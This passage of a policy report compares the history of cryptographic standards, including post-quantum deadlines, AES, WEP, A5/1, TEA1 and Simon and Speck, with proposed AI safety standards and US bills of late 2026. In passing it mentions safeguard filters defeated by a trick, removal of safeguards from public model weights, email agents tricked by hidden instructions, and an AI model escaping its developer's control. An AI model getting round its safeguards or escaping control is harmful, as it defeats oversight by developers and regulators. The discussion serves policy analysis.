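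Signatures are usually less urgent, because a forger needs the quantum computer while people still rely on the signature, which probably explains why their deadline is a year later. The exception is hardware that cannot change how it checks software updates. Anyone who learned to forge the maker's signature could install anything on the device, and the maker could not repair it. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* notes that such devices need quantum-resistant signatures from the start if they will be in service for many years. Vought told agencies to prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that cannot support the new algorithms.

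Replacing an algorithm is cheaper in systems designed to make the change easy, a property engineers call cryptographic agility. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes one design in which the application requests encryption without naming an algorithm, and a separate layer of software looks up the algorithm and key size that the organization's policy currently requires. Vought recommends keeping that choice in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without new software. Agility also creates a risk, because an attacker may trick two computers into choosing an old algorithm when they negotiate which one to use, so administrators also need to be able to turn old algorithms off.

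### How often deadlines slip

In 2005, NIST first published its plan to raise the minimum strength of federal cryptography from 80 bits to 112 by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013, and gave SHA-1 signatures the same three-year extension. In 2019 it required agencies to support TLS 1.3 by January 2024, but that deadline is now 2 January 2030. For national security systems, the NSA-run program that evaluates commercial products will make CNSA 2.0 mandatory from January 2028, according to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*. That looks like a one-year delay for those products.

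The deadlines for Triple DES and for sensitive systems were moved earlier instead. These cases are too few to give a failure rate, but NIST extended the 2010 deadline because agencies and vendors weren't ready, and it could bring the Triple DES deadline forward because most of the work of replacing the cipher was done. The schedules themselves can also be late. A revision of SP 800-131A by Barker and Roginsky (2024), which proposes a timetable for retiring SHA-1 and some other hash functions, was still a draft in April 2026.

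Agencies are not ready for the quantum deadlines either. GAO found that none of 24 major agencies had fully completed all three tasks it checked: listing their vulnerable systems, estimating the cost of replacing the cryptography, and testing the new algorithms. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news article about the audit, only one agency had a complete list of its priority systems, 18 lacked expertise in cryptography and in making such lists, and none had tested the new algorithms. The White House has estimated the cost for priority systems at about $7.1 billion, much of it for replacing old equipment. GAO finished the underlying report in September 2025, before the executive order, so some agencies may have improved since.

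NIST says past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. The first deadline for sensitive systems comes just over six years after NIST published the new standards, so some agencies will probably miss the new deadlines. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) quotes NIST's assessment that these deadlines "leave little margin".

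### The clock in AI

AI benchmarks become obsolete much faster. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the benchmark in June and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. Saturation within 14 months is not unusual. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, in a little over a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about 20 months.

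A FIPS can take a year just to get from draft to approval, so one that named a particular AI test might be outdated by the time it took effect.

An exhausted benchmark fails differently from a broken cipher, though. Suppose a rule requires strong safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of biological knowledge. If every new model scores 98 percent, the rule still correctly requires safeguards for all of them, but officials can no longer use the test to tell a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. The failure is worse when a high score earns permission, as in a test of how well a model refuses harmful requests, because developers may have trained their models on similar questions without making them safer in general.

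### An expiry date or a review trigger

The standard could describe what evaluators must measure and how they qualify a new test. The current test questions could go in a separate document that NIST can replace within weeks. FIPS 140-3 already works somewhat like this. The questions would then expire after perhaps 12 months, and the Secretary of Commerce would not have to approve each new set.

A trigger could force an earlier review. The trigger might be any model scoring above 90 percent on a capability test, or an outside team getting past a safeguard in less than a stated number of hours. Real incidents could also count, if developers had to report them. In November 2026, NIST published a report on a workshop about AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The report could help NIST define which incidents should trigger a review. Someone other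 than the developers should decide, on a public record, whether a trigger has been met. Otherwise a promised review may never happen, as seems to be the case with NIST's 2016 process document.

DES had regular reviews, but they achieved little while there was nothing to replace it. For an AI standard, work on a successor test would need to begin the day the first test took effect, much as NIST keeps HQC as a backup for Kyber. The successor's questions would have to stay secret until it came into use, so outsiders could check only the method and a sample of them.

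The hardest choice is what to do if a test's retirement date arrives before its replacement is ready. Developers would benefit from any delay if the requirement lapsed, while keeping the old test in force would give false assurance. A third option is to keep existing models on the market but bar the release of more capable ones until a new test exists. That would give developers a strong reason to help build the test, but it could hold back harmless models because a small agency was late. A limited extension, with published reasons and extra manual testing, would reduce that risk, though NIST's record suggests officials would use it often.

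### When a safeguard standard is withdrawn

NIST might approve a type of filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens, and researchers might then discover a trick that defeats every version. NIST could advise against the filter within days, as it did with Dual_EC_DRBG, long before formally withdrawing the standard. Developers would need to act on that advice.

The developer would have to find every product that relies on the filter, including those its customers have built, a task most federal agencies failed in GAO's audit. It would then switch to another approved safeguard and retest it with each model. If no alternative was ready, the developer could remove the dangerous capability, limit access to vetted users or suspend the service. A developer that had kept the filter separate from the model could replace it much faster than one that had trained the protection into the model's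 weights. Agencies want encryption algorithms they can change in a configuration file for the same reason.

Deprecation would be harder to justify for AI safeguards than for ciphers, because a developer that kept a weak safeguard would mostly be accepting a risk on other people's behalf. Legacy use has no safe equivalent for AI models, because a model behind a broken filter can give new dangerous answers every day, whereas decrypting an old file creates no new secret for an attacker to steal.

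A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Anyone who downloaded the model can wait for a better method of removing its safeguards, much as an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages until a quantum computer can decrypt them. A developer that publishes weights would therefore need safeguards that last as long as the model's abilities remain dangerous, and a safeguard standard with a 12-month expiry date could not ensure that.

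## Do other countries accept standards written in the United States?

NIST's standards bind only the US government and its contractors, but private organizations worldwide use AES, and many governments recommend it. Some of these governments also keep national ciphers, and several are now choosing their own post-quantum methods.

### How AES reached foreign products

AES spread abroad mainly through other standards that use it. Engineers who write a standard for electronic driving licences need a cipher, and citing one is easier than designing one. Leech and colleagues list ISO standards that cite FIPS 197, which defines AES, as a normative reference, so nobody can follow those standards without also following FIPS 197. Those issued between 2008 and 2010 include standards for digital cinema, road tolls, home networks and driving licences. The IEEE's Wi-Fi standard has included AES since 2004,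 so almost every phone and laptop has it.

Standards committees treated NIST's competition as a reason to trust AES. When the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, wanted to cite the AES standard, it had to answer questions about the document's quality and maturity. It answered both by saying that AES was the outcome of a contest and had gone through NIST's review. Earlier adoptions also made the citation easier to justify, since the ITU could add that other standards already cited AES, including one for encrypting internet calls.

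NIST promotes its algorithms abroad. In an internal NIST email, *Standards of interest to the USG community*, Chen (2022) described taking approved algorithms to ISO to win international acceptance. NIST also promoted them to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, and to the IEEE's wireless engineers.

Some foreign governments wanted their own experts to check AES. NESSIE, a project that the European Union funded from 2000 to 2002, held an open call for algorithms. Its final portfolio included AES and MISTY1, a Japanese cipher. The check was not fully independent, because one of the project's eight partners was the university in Leuven where both of AES's designers had studied.

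### Competition, licence or market?

The ITU's answers suggest that the open competition helped. But SHA-256 is just as common abroad, and the NSA designed it without any competition. Bitcoin depends on it, though its early users tended to distrust governments. Cryptographers could study SHA-256 from the start and have never broken it, which may matter more to foreign users than how NIST chose it.

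Foreign designers probably helped too. Ten of the 15 AES candidates had at least one designer outside the United States, and a Belgian winner made it harder to claim that the NSA had written the cipher. However, Japan's Camellia had many of the same advantages but lacked the US government as a customer, and far fewer products use it. The telecommunications company NTT, whose AES entry had lost, designed Camellia with Mitsubishi in 2000 and let people use it without royalties. European and Japanese evaluators approved it, and ISO lists it in the same standard as AES.

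Free licensing was not enough by itself either. Leech and colleagues name Blowfish, IDEA and RC5 as alternatives to DES in the mid-1990s, none of which had established itself as clearly better than DES or Triple DES. IDEA and RC5 were patented, but Blowfish was free.

The American market therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation. US companies built AES into operating systems and network equipment for federal buyers and sold much the same products abroad. They could because the government had relaxed its export rules in January 2000, nine months before NIST chose Rijndael. These comparisons are rough, since AES had all the advantages at once, but they suggest that openness made AES acceptable abroad and that it became common there through American products.

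### Countries with their own algorithms

| Country | Algorithms or program | First public | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | GOST ciphers | 1994 | Two ciphers in the standard of 2015 |
| Japan | Camellia | 2000 | In ISO's cipher standard |
| China | SM2, SM3, SM4 and ZUC | By 2012 | ISO adopted them between 2018 and 2021 |
| Germany | Recommends FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece | 2020 | Recommends them alongside Kyber |
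| South Korea | Post-quantum competition | 2021 | Four winners, national standards in preparation |
| China | Next-generation program | 2025 | Submissions closed in June 2026 |
| Vietnam | Post-quantum standards based on NIST's | 2026 | Three drafts open for comment |

Russia's GOST standards go back to a Soviet cipher that the government adopted in 1989 and kept restricted until 1994. The 2015 standard keeps that cipher under the name Magma and adds a newer one, Kuznyechik. Kuznyechik's designers had not published how they made its substitution table, and in 2016 researchers found an unexpected structure in it. Nobody has turned the structure into an attack, but it made foreign cryptographers suspicious, much as the unexplained substitution tables in DES had.

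China uses its SM algorithms for what its law calls commercial cryptography, which protects information that is not a state secret. The algorithms do the same jobs as NIST's standards: SM2 signs messages, SM3 is a hash function, and SM4 and ZUC are ciphers. China submitted them to ISO, as NIST does with its own. China still maintains the family, and a consultation on revising part of SM9, a later addition, ran until 13 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Technology SM9*.

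China has held post-quantum competitions as well. QApp's *CACR post-quantum competition* describes the national competition that the Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research announced in 2018. The competition drew 36 entries, and the association named the winners in January 2020, less than a year after the deadline. NIST evaluated the entries to its own competition for more than four years, and needed that time to learn that Rainbow and SIKE were weak.

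The new program is more international. According to the *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards announced the program on 5 February 2025 and invited comments on its draft requirements from anyone in the world. Guilin Wang (2025) soon posted the announcement to NIST's own mailing list. In October 2025 the institute called for public-key methods and hash functions, and it also plans a call for block ciphers. Designers could update their entries until 30 June 2026. The institute will next check the entries and name the first-round candidates.

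It promises public review and reports after each round, but it also reserves the right to modify the winners. NIST caused an outcry when it tried to modify the winner of its SHA-3 competition. Global Times' *China's homegrown Origin Wukong superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities* cites a March 2026 Reuters report that national post-quantum standards are likely within three years.

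Intelligence services were much more closely involved in South Korea's competition, which began in 2021, than in AES. The Asia Business Daily's *'Unbreakable National Encryption with Quantum Technology'... Government Launches Pilot Project* reports that a research group under the National Intelligence Service ran the competition, and that the Military Counterintelligence Command helped develop SMAUG-T, one of the winners. The NSA had entered no cipher for AES. Outsiders did scrutinize the South Korean candidates, however. Bernstein, Cottaar and colleagues (2024), in *Report on evaluation of KpqC Round-2 candidates*, analyzed the security, proofs and efficiency of all eight designs left in the second round.

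In January 2025 the organizers announced four winners: SMAUG-T and NTRU+ for key agreement, and HAETAE and AIMer for digital signatures. *Memory-Efficient Implementation of SMAUG-T and HAETAE* (Hyoung, Cho and colleagues, 2026) still describes both algorithms as targets for national standardization. A national algorithm gives a country more control but may rely on the same mathematics as NIST's standards. All the winners except AIMer use structured lattices, as Kyber and Dilithium do, so a broad attack on structured lattices could break all five.

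Germany accepts NIST's choice but also wants a more cautious option. Since 2020, its Federal Office for Information Security has recommended FrodoKEM, which lacks Kyber's regular structure, and Classic McEliece, a code-based method that NIST studied for years without standardizing. The office also advises combining post-quantum key agreement with an older method. International standards can also influence NIST, which said in 2025 that it might later base a standard for Classic McEliece on ISO's version.

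Vietnam has taken a middle course. VietNamNet's *Việt Nam công bố 3 dự thảo tiêu chuẩn mật mã* reports that Vietnam's government cipher agency presented three draft standards on 17 October 2026. Two are ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's names for Kyber and Dilithium. The third, HB-PQSign, adapts SPHINCS+ with Vietnam's own parameters. According to Báo Mới's *Làm chủ công nghệ lõi mật mã*, using a public algorithm unchanged does not amount to mastering the technology behind it.

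### Did Dual_EC_DRBG cause the split?

Some experts attribute China's new program to fear of American back doors and a wish for technological self-reliance, according to New Scientist, as cited in The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts*. The fear is reasonable after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, but the split began earlier. Russia's cipher was public 12 years before NIST standardized Dual_EC_DRBG. China published the cipher now called SM4 in January 2006, five months before NIST's standard appeared, and made all four of its main algorithms industry standards the year before the Snowden leaks.

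Distrust of American cryptography predates 2013. Critics suspected the NSA of weakening DES in the 1970s. Pravda.ru's *Китай разрабатывает собственные стандарты шифрования, опасаясь черных ходов США* reports that Dustin Moody of NIST said China, like Russia, historically distrusted Western cryptographic standards. A Russian outlet's account of an American official's remarks about China is weak evidence, though the dates support his claim.

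Industrial policy explains part of the pattern. NESSIE's aims in 2000 included strengthening European research and industry. In South Korea, Samsung SDS developed AIMer with a university and planned to support customers' migration through its own cloud platform. China's five-year plan of March 2026 lists quantum technologies first among its future industries. *China's Quantum Flywheel* (Huber, 2026) finds that the party's guidance calls for both self-reliance and international collaboration.

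Security policy is hard to separate from support for domestic industry. The head of Vietnam's cryptographic institute argues that a country risks foreign control of its secrets if it has not mastered its own cryptography, from design to testing, which would make a domestic industry a security measure.

Governments can guard against hidden trapdoors by insisting on public designs with explained constants, but trapdoors are not their only worry. Kyber meets that condition, and Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding, who works at a university in China, as one of its inventors, yet China is still looking for alternatives. A government could suspect that the NSA knows attacks nobody else does, as it did with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, and explaining the constants would not rule that out.

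Some of the disagreement is purely technical. Xiaoyun Wang, who helped find the 2005 attack on SHA-1, argues that the lattices in the international standards have lost some security because of their regular structure. She prefers lattices without that structure, and Germany recommends FrodoKEM for a similar reason.

The affair may have reinforced these motives. It probably hurt the NSA's own proposals most. ISO later refused two of the agency's ciphers, for example. Britain, the European Union and Australia still aligned with NIST's post-quantum standards.

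### Three routes for AI safety standards

A government that wants its AI safety standards used abroad has to decide which countries should help write them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups in which government AI institutes could take part.

| Participants | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
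|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, EU, UK, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and its sister body, the IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

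The ratings are judgments. The ISO committee scores low on responsiveness because it typically revises standards only every five years, and high on legitimacy because it had 39 participating members in 2024, including Brazil, India and Rwanda. It scores low on expertise because its members are mostly general standards bodies. ISO adopted the Dual_EC_DRBG generator a year before NIST did, which shows why expertise matters. ISO also sells most of its standards, whereas anyone can download NIST's for free.

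The three groups could work in sequence. Like-minded countries could write a standard quickly and submit it to ISO later, much as NIST did with AES. The paper assumes, however, that other governments would see the American institute as a safety body. That institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026, and its mandate now includes helping secure US dominance of international standards. Foreign governments therefore have reason to suspect that its tests will favor American companies. Accepting foreign entrants and publishing a record of the decision would help reduce that suspicion, as they did for AES.

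### When the standard restrains a country's own companies

A French bank that adopts AES protects its own data, whatever German banks do. If France made an AI developer hold back a model until it passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, the developer would lose sales. People everywhere would gain some protection, but only a little if a competitor abroad released a similar model the same week. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for the others, or to adopt the standard and enforce it loosely.

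Some AI standards resemble AES in this respect. A developer that protects its model weights from thieves benefits directly, and so does a company whose email agent ignores hidden instructions. Such standards could spread without a treaty. Limits on what a developer may release would probably need an agreement and a way for each side to check the other's compliance. A government can't tell from outside whether a foreign laboratory tested its model honestly, whereas a mistake in one computer's use of AES soon shows up when another computer with the same key can't decrypt its messages.

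Rival powers have cooperated on sensitive technology before. In the 1990s American scientists worked with Russian and Chinese colleagues on storing and monitoring nuclear material, sharing procedures but not weapon designs. AI evaluators could share test methods without sharing models. But those nuclear exchanges mostly helped each country guard its own material, and the one with China ended in 1999 amid American accusations of espionage.

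The United States has an advantage with AI that it lacked with AES, because American companies make many of the leading models. A binding American standard could protect foreign users even if their governments never adopted it, provided that it covered the versions sold abroad. It would not cover models released by developers in other countries. Foreign users would also depend on the US government to keep the standard strict. They could keep using AES even if the United States weakened its encryption standard, but under a weakened AI safety standard they would get whatever model the American developer chose to release.

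## Do government-written standards do better than industry consensus?

Governments and consensus bodies have each written good cryptographic standards and bad ones, so who wrote a standard is a poor guide to its quality. Quality depends more on whether independent experts could read the design before people depended on it, and whether anyone had to answer their objections. In American AI policy, the main alternative to a government standard is often a plan that each developer writes for itself, rather than an industry consensus.

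### Three weak designs from committees

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard, which an IEEE committee published in 1997. It used RC4, a cipher that stretches a key into a long string of random-looking bits. The sender adds these bits to the message and the receiver removes them. The same string must never be used for two messages, because an eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted messages cancels the string out and learns how the originals differ. WEP therefore added a different 24-bit number to the key for each packet. But there are only about 16.8 million 24-bit numbers, and a busy network could use them all in five hours. If a network card picked them at random, one would probably repeat within about 5,000 packets.

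In 2001 Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner described this flaw and several others. That summer Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to work out the key from enough traffic, and by 2007 researchers in Darmstadt could do it in under a minute. The IEEE approved a replacement based on AES in 2004, but many users were slow to switch. Thieves who stole at least 45 million card numbers from the retailer TJX reportedly got in through a shop's WEP network in 2005.

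Anyone could buy the text of the WEP standard, and its cipher, RC4, had been public since somebody leaked it in 1994. But few cryptographers helped write WEP, and nobody stood to gain from breaking the draft. American export rules explain the original 40-bit key, but WEP's initialization vectors repeat whatever the key length.

A European committee designed A5/1 in the late 1980s to encrypt calls on GSM, the second generation of mobile phones, and kept it secret. The key was nominally 64 bits long, but operators set ten of those bits to zero. Jan Arild Audestad, who worked on GSM, told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten in 2014 that Britain wanted only 48 bits, West Germany wanted more because it feared East German eavesdroppers, and 54 was the compromise. In 1999 Marc Briceno and his colleagues reconstructed the cipher from a phone. Within a year Alex Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner published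 an attack that, after a long preparatory calculation, could find a key in about a second from two minutes of a call.

TETRA is a radio system for police forces, railways and power companies. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, standardized it in 1995 with four secret ciphers. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio and reported in 2023 that one of them, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits. A computer can try all 4.3 billion possible keys in about a minute. The researchers found no such weakness in TEA2, which European police use. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined TEA1's strength. A few months later, it decided to publish all the ciphers.

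Governments seem to have wanted the ciphers A5/1 and TEA1 to be weak, and the industry committees let them arrange this in private. Both ciphers are nonetheless often cited as failures of industry standards.

### Why ISO refused Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck in 2013 as ciphers for small devices such as sensors. It then proposed them to ISO's subcommittee on security techniques, where each national delegation has a vote. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from several US allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, feared that the NSA knew how to break the ciphers.

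Nobody had shown that the NSA could break Simon and Speck, the ciphers it had proposed as an international standard. The best published attacks covered roughly 70 percent of the rounds, about the same share as for Rijndael when NIST chose it. Delegates to the ISO subcommittee objected mainly that the NSA had not explained its design choices. Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer in the Belgian delegation, said that the agency's representatives refused to answer questions. The NSA dropped the smallest versions and published a fuller explanation in 2017, but the subcommittee ended the project in 2018.

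The same subcommittee had accepted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005 under much the same rules. By the time it considered Simon and Speck, the delegates had read the Snowden documents, and some of them were academics who wouldn't accept a design without reasons. The consensus process let the delegates refuse the NSA, but they still needed the knowledge and the will to do it. Another ISO subcommittee, which deals with radio tags, adopted both ciphers in 2018.

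The refusal may have deprived users of two sound ciphers. NIST meanwhile ran an open competition for the same purpose and in 2023 chose Ascon, which European academics had designed. NIST published the standard in 2025.

### Does secrecy explain more than authorship?

The table compares eight well-known designs. They are not a random sample, and people remember failures better than successes.

| Design | Who wrote or chose it | Public before use? | What happened |
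|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Two academics, chosen by NIST | Yes | No practical attack on the cipher |
| SKIPJACK | NSA | No | No practical attack on the full cipher, but few buyers |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA, then ANSI, ISO and NIST | Yes, except the origin of its constants | Experts warned early and NIST acted late |
| WEP | IEEE committee | Yes | Broken after about 4 years |
| A5/1 | European GSM committee | No | Broken after about 12 years |
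| TEA1 | ETSI | No | Weakness public after 28 years |
| KASUMI | ETSI and partners | Yes | No practical attack on calls |
| TLS 1.3 | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Yes | No serious flaw so far |

Secrecy helps weak designs survive. WEP, which was published, lasted four years before outsiders broke it, while the secret ciphers A5/1 and TEA1 lasted 12 and 28 years. Secrecy also lets a government weaken a design without anyone noticing. But a secret cipher isn't necessarily weak, as SKIPJACK shows.

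KASUMI, the cipher for third-generation phones, came from the European telephone industry, as A5/1 had. ETSI based KASUMI on MISTY1, a Japanese cipher that cryptographers had already studied, and published the result. In 2010 researchers broke it, but only under conditions that don't arise in real phone calls. The change from A5/1 to KASUMI shows that a standards committee can produce a much better cipher without a government writing the standard. But KASUMI had more expert designers as well as more openness, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

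TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, is probably the best example of consensus working. Anyone can join the IETF's mailing lists for free. Its TLS working group published 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018 and encouraged academics to attack them. In 2016 Cas Cremers and his colleagues found that a planned combination of features would have let an attacker impersonate a user, and the group changed the design. The group also refused a request from banks to keep an older key-exchange method that let them decrypt recorded traffic in their own data centers. TLS 1.3 therefore received the same kind of hostile review as AES, but without a prize or a government judge.

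TLS 1.3 took about four years and AES almost five, so neither process is clearly faster. Adoption is a poor guide to quality. A5/1 reached billions of phones because every GSM phone had to support it, and browser makers adopted TLS 1.3 quickly partly because their engineers had helped write it.

### Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act gives industry-led standards bodies an important role. The act sets general duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and European standards bodies write harmonized standards for them at the European Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers.

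In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. That month the two bodies agreed to let some late drafts skip the final vote. Their committee had an unusually hard task because the act did not become law until more than a year after the request, and engineers had to write testable rules about fundamental rights. The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the duties themselves. The main group of high-risk rules was due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

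In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of the committee's members. It found that 55 percent of them worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent for civil society. Standards bodies respond to such criticism by noting that the experts only draft the text, that national members vote on it after public consultation, and that the EU pays consumer, labor and environmental groups to take part. This response has some merit, since a headcount can't show whose wording ended up in the standard. But a large company can send several engineers to years of meetings, while a charity may have one person covering a dozen committees.

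The Commission took another approach to general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. It appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, and about 1,000 participants commented on it. The experts finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late but less than ten months after they began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The experts did not need consensus to decide what to write, which probably explains much of the difference in speed. However, a code can also leave more detail open than a harmonized standard.

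The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how organizations manage AI. An organization must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, consider how its systems may affect people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It must also compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify leaving any out. Outside auditors can certify the result. But the standard sets no limit on what a model may do and no score that a safeguard must reach, whereas FIPS 197 (the AES standard) specifies exactly which output is correct. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that a company has a system for managing risk, but two developers could both hold one even if one's model refused dangerous requests far more often than the other's.

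### The American proposals of late 2026

Congress had passed none of the leading American proposals by the end of November 2026, but Democrats had just won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the majorities as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

Twenty organizations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking Congress to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards and to require independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter doesn't name an agency or a method for choosing the standards.

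Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed that NIST write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. An independent auditor would have to confirm that a model met them before its release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This is close to the FIPS model, except that it would bind private developers. Cantwell has published principles but not yet a bill, and an aide told reporters that the penalties were still undecided, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's AI center would write only voluntary testing standards.

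Senator Mark Warner also favors NIST. In July his office published *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), which proposes a SAFE AI Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the act as a NIST-led process to test and verify models, with a ban on software meant to bypass their safety controls. Three House members are preparing another bill with the same short name. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, proposes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

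*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, treats AI more like nuclear material. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards for each level. They would have six months to publish the scale, after testing it against real incidents.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act leaves more to developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that companies training frontier models would write plans for managing severe risks and submit to outside verification. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, reports that developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The bill also has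 a separate category for "very large" developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft with a similar structure (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September letter | Government | Independent auditors | Not specified |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with other agencies | Government and independent experts | No release before an audit |
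| Hazard-level framework | NIST, laboratories and other agencies | Federal examiners inside each company | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Each developer, in its own plan | Independent verification organizations | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Each developer, in its own plan | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Court order, at Commerce's request |

The last two proposals don't require anyone to agree on a common standard, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had kept its promises even if those promises were weak. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), partly addressed this problem by having licensed auditors also judge whether the developer's plan was adequate. But then each auditor would in effect set a standard one company at a time, and developers would have a reason to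 look for the most lenient auditor.

The government's power to act also differs sharply. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale, but a judge could act before any such harm occurred.

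A separate bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make the NSA's judgment decisive. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would submit models to the agency for a review of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and could generally release them only if they followed its recommendations. The government would write the standard, but unless the NSA published its reasons, outsiders could check it no more easily than they could check TEA1.

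In November a group advising California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan has since proposed keeping stricter state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

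### The case for industry-led standards

Developers know their models best, and they wrote safety policies before any agency did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds shared elements, such as capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. A government author would probably start from the same material. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticizing one proposed federal framework, notes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their successors). Under that proposal, NIST's AI center would develop the methods later with the firms it was measuring, so the standard would not be independent just because NIST issued it. The institute also warns that Congress might override state laws before a federal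 system is ready to replace them.

The argument from speed favors company policies more than formal consensus. A developer can revise its own policy in a week, while the European committee needed more than two years to get its first draft to public consultation. Britain's AI Security Institute is trying a less formal approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

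Trade is a better argument for formal consensus. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If the United States writes its own standard for AI models, an exporter may have to test each model twice. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have had NIST and the Energy Department promote private-sector-led standards abroad. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, objects to a costly patchwork of American rules and wants one federal statute that overrides state law, but that argument supports a single standard regardless of who writes it.

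Political control may be the most serious worry about government-written standards. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, NIST's AI center, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could use that influence to favor a friendly company, punish a critical one, or keep the rules secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it.

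No president can give orders to ISO, and a committee with members from many countries is harder to capture than one agency. But A5/1 shows that governments can still get their way inside a committee. The proposals offer other protections. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval to stop a model, and the hazard-level framework would keep its examiners out of content moderation and business decisions. Neither measure would protect the NIST scientists who write the standard from pressure to change it.

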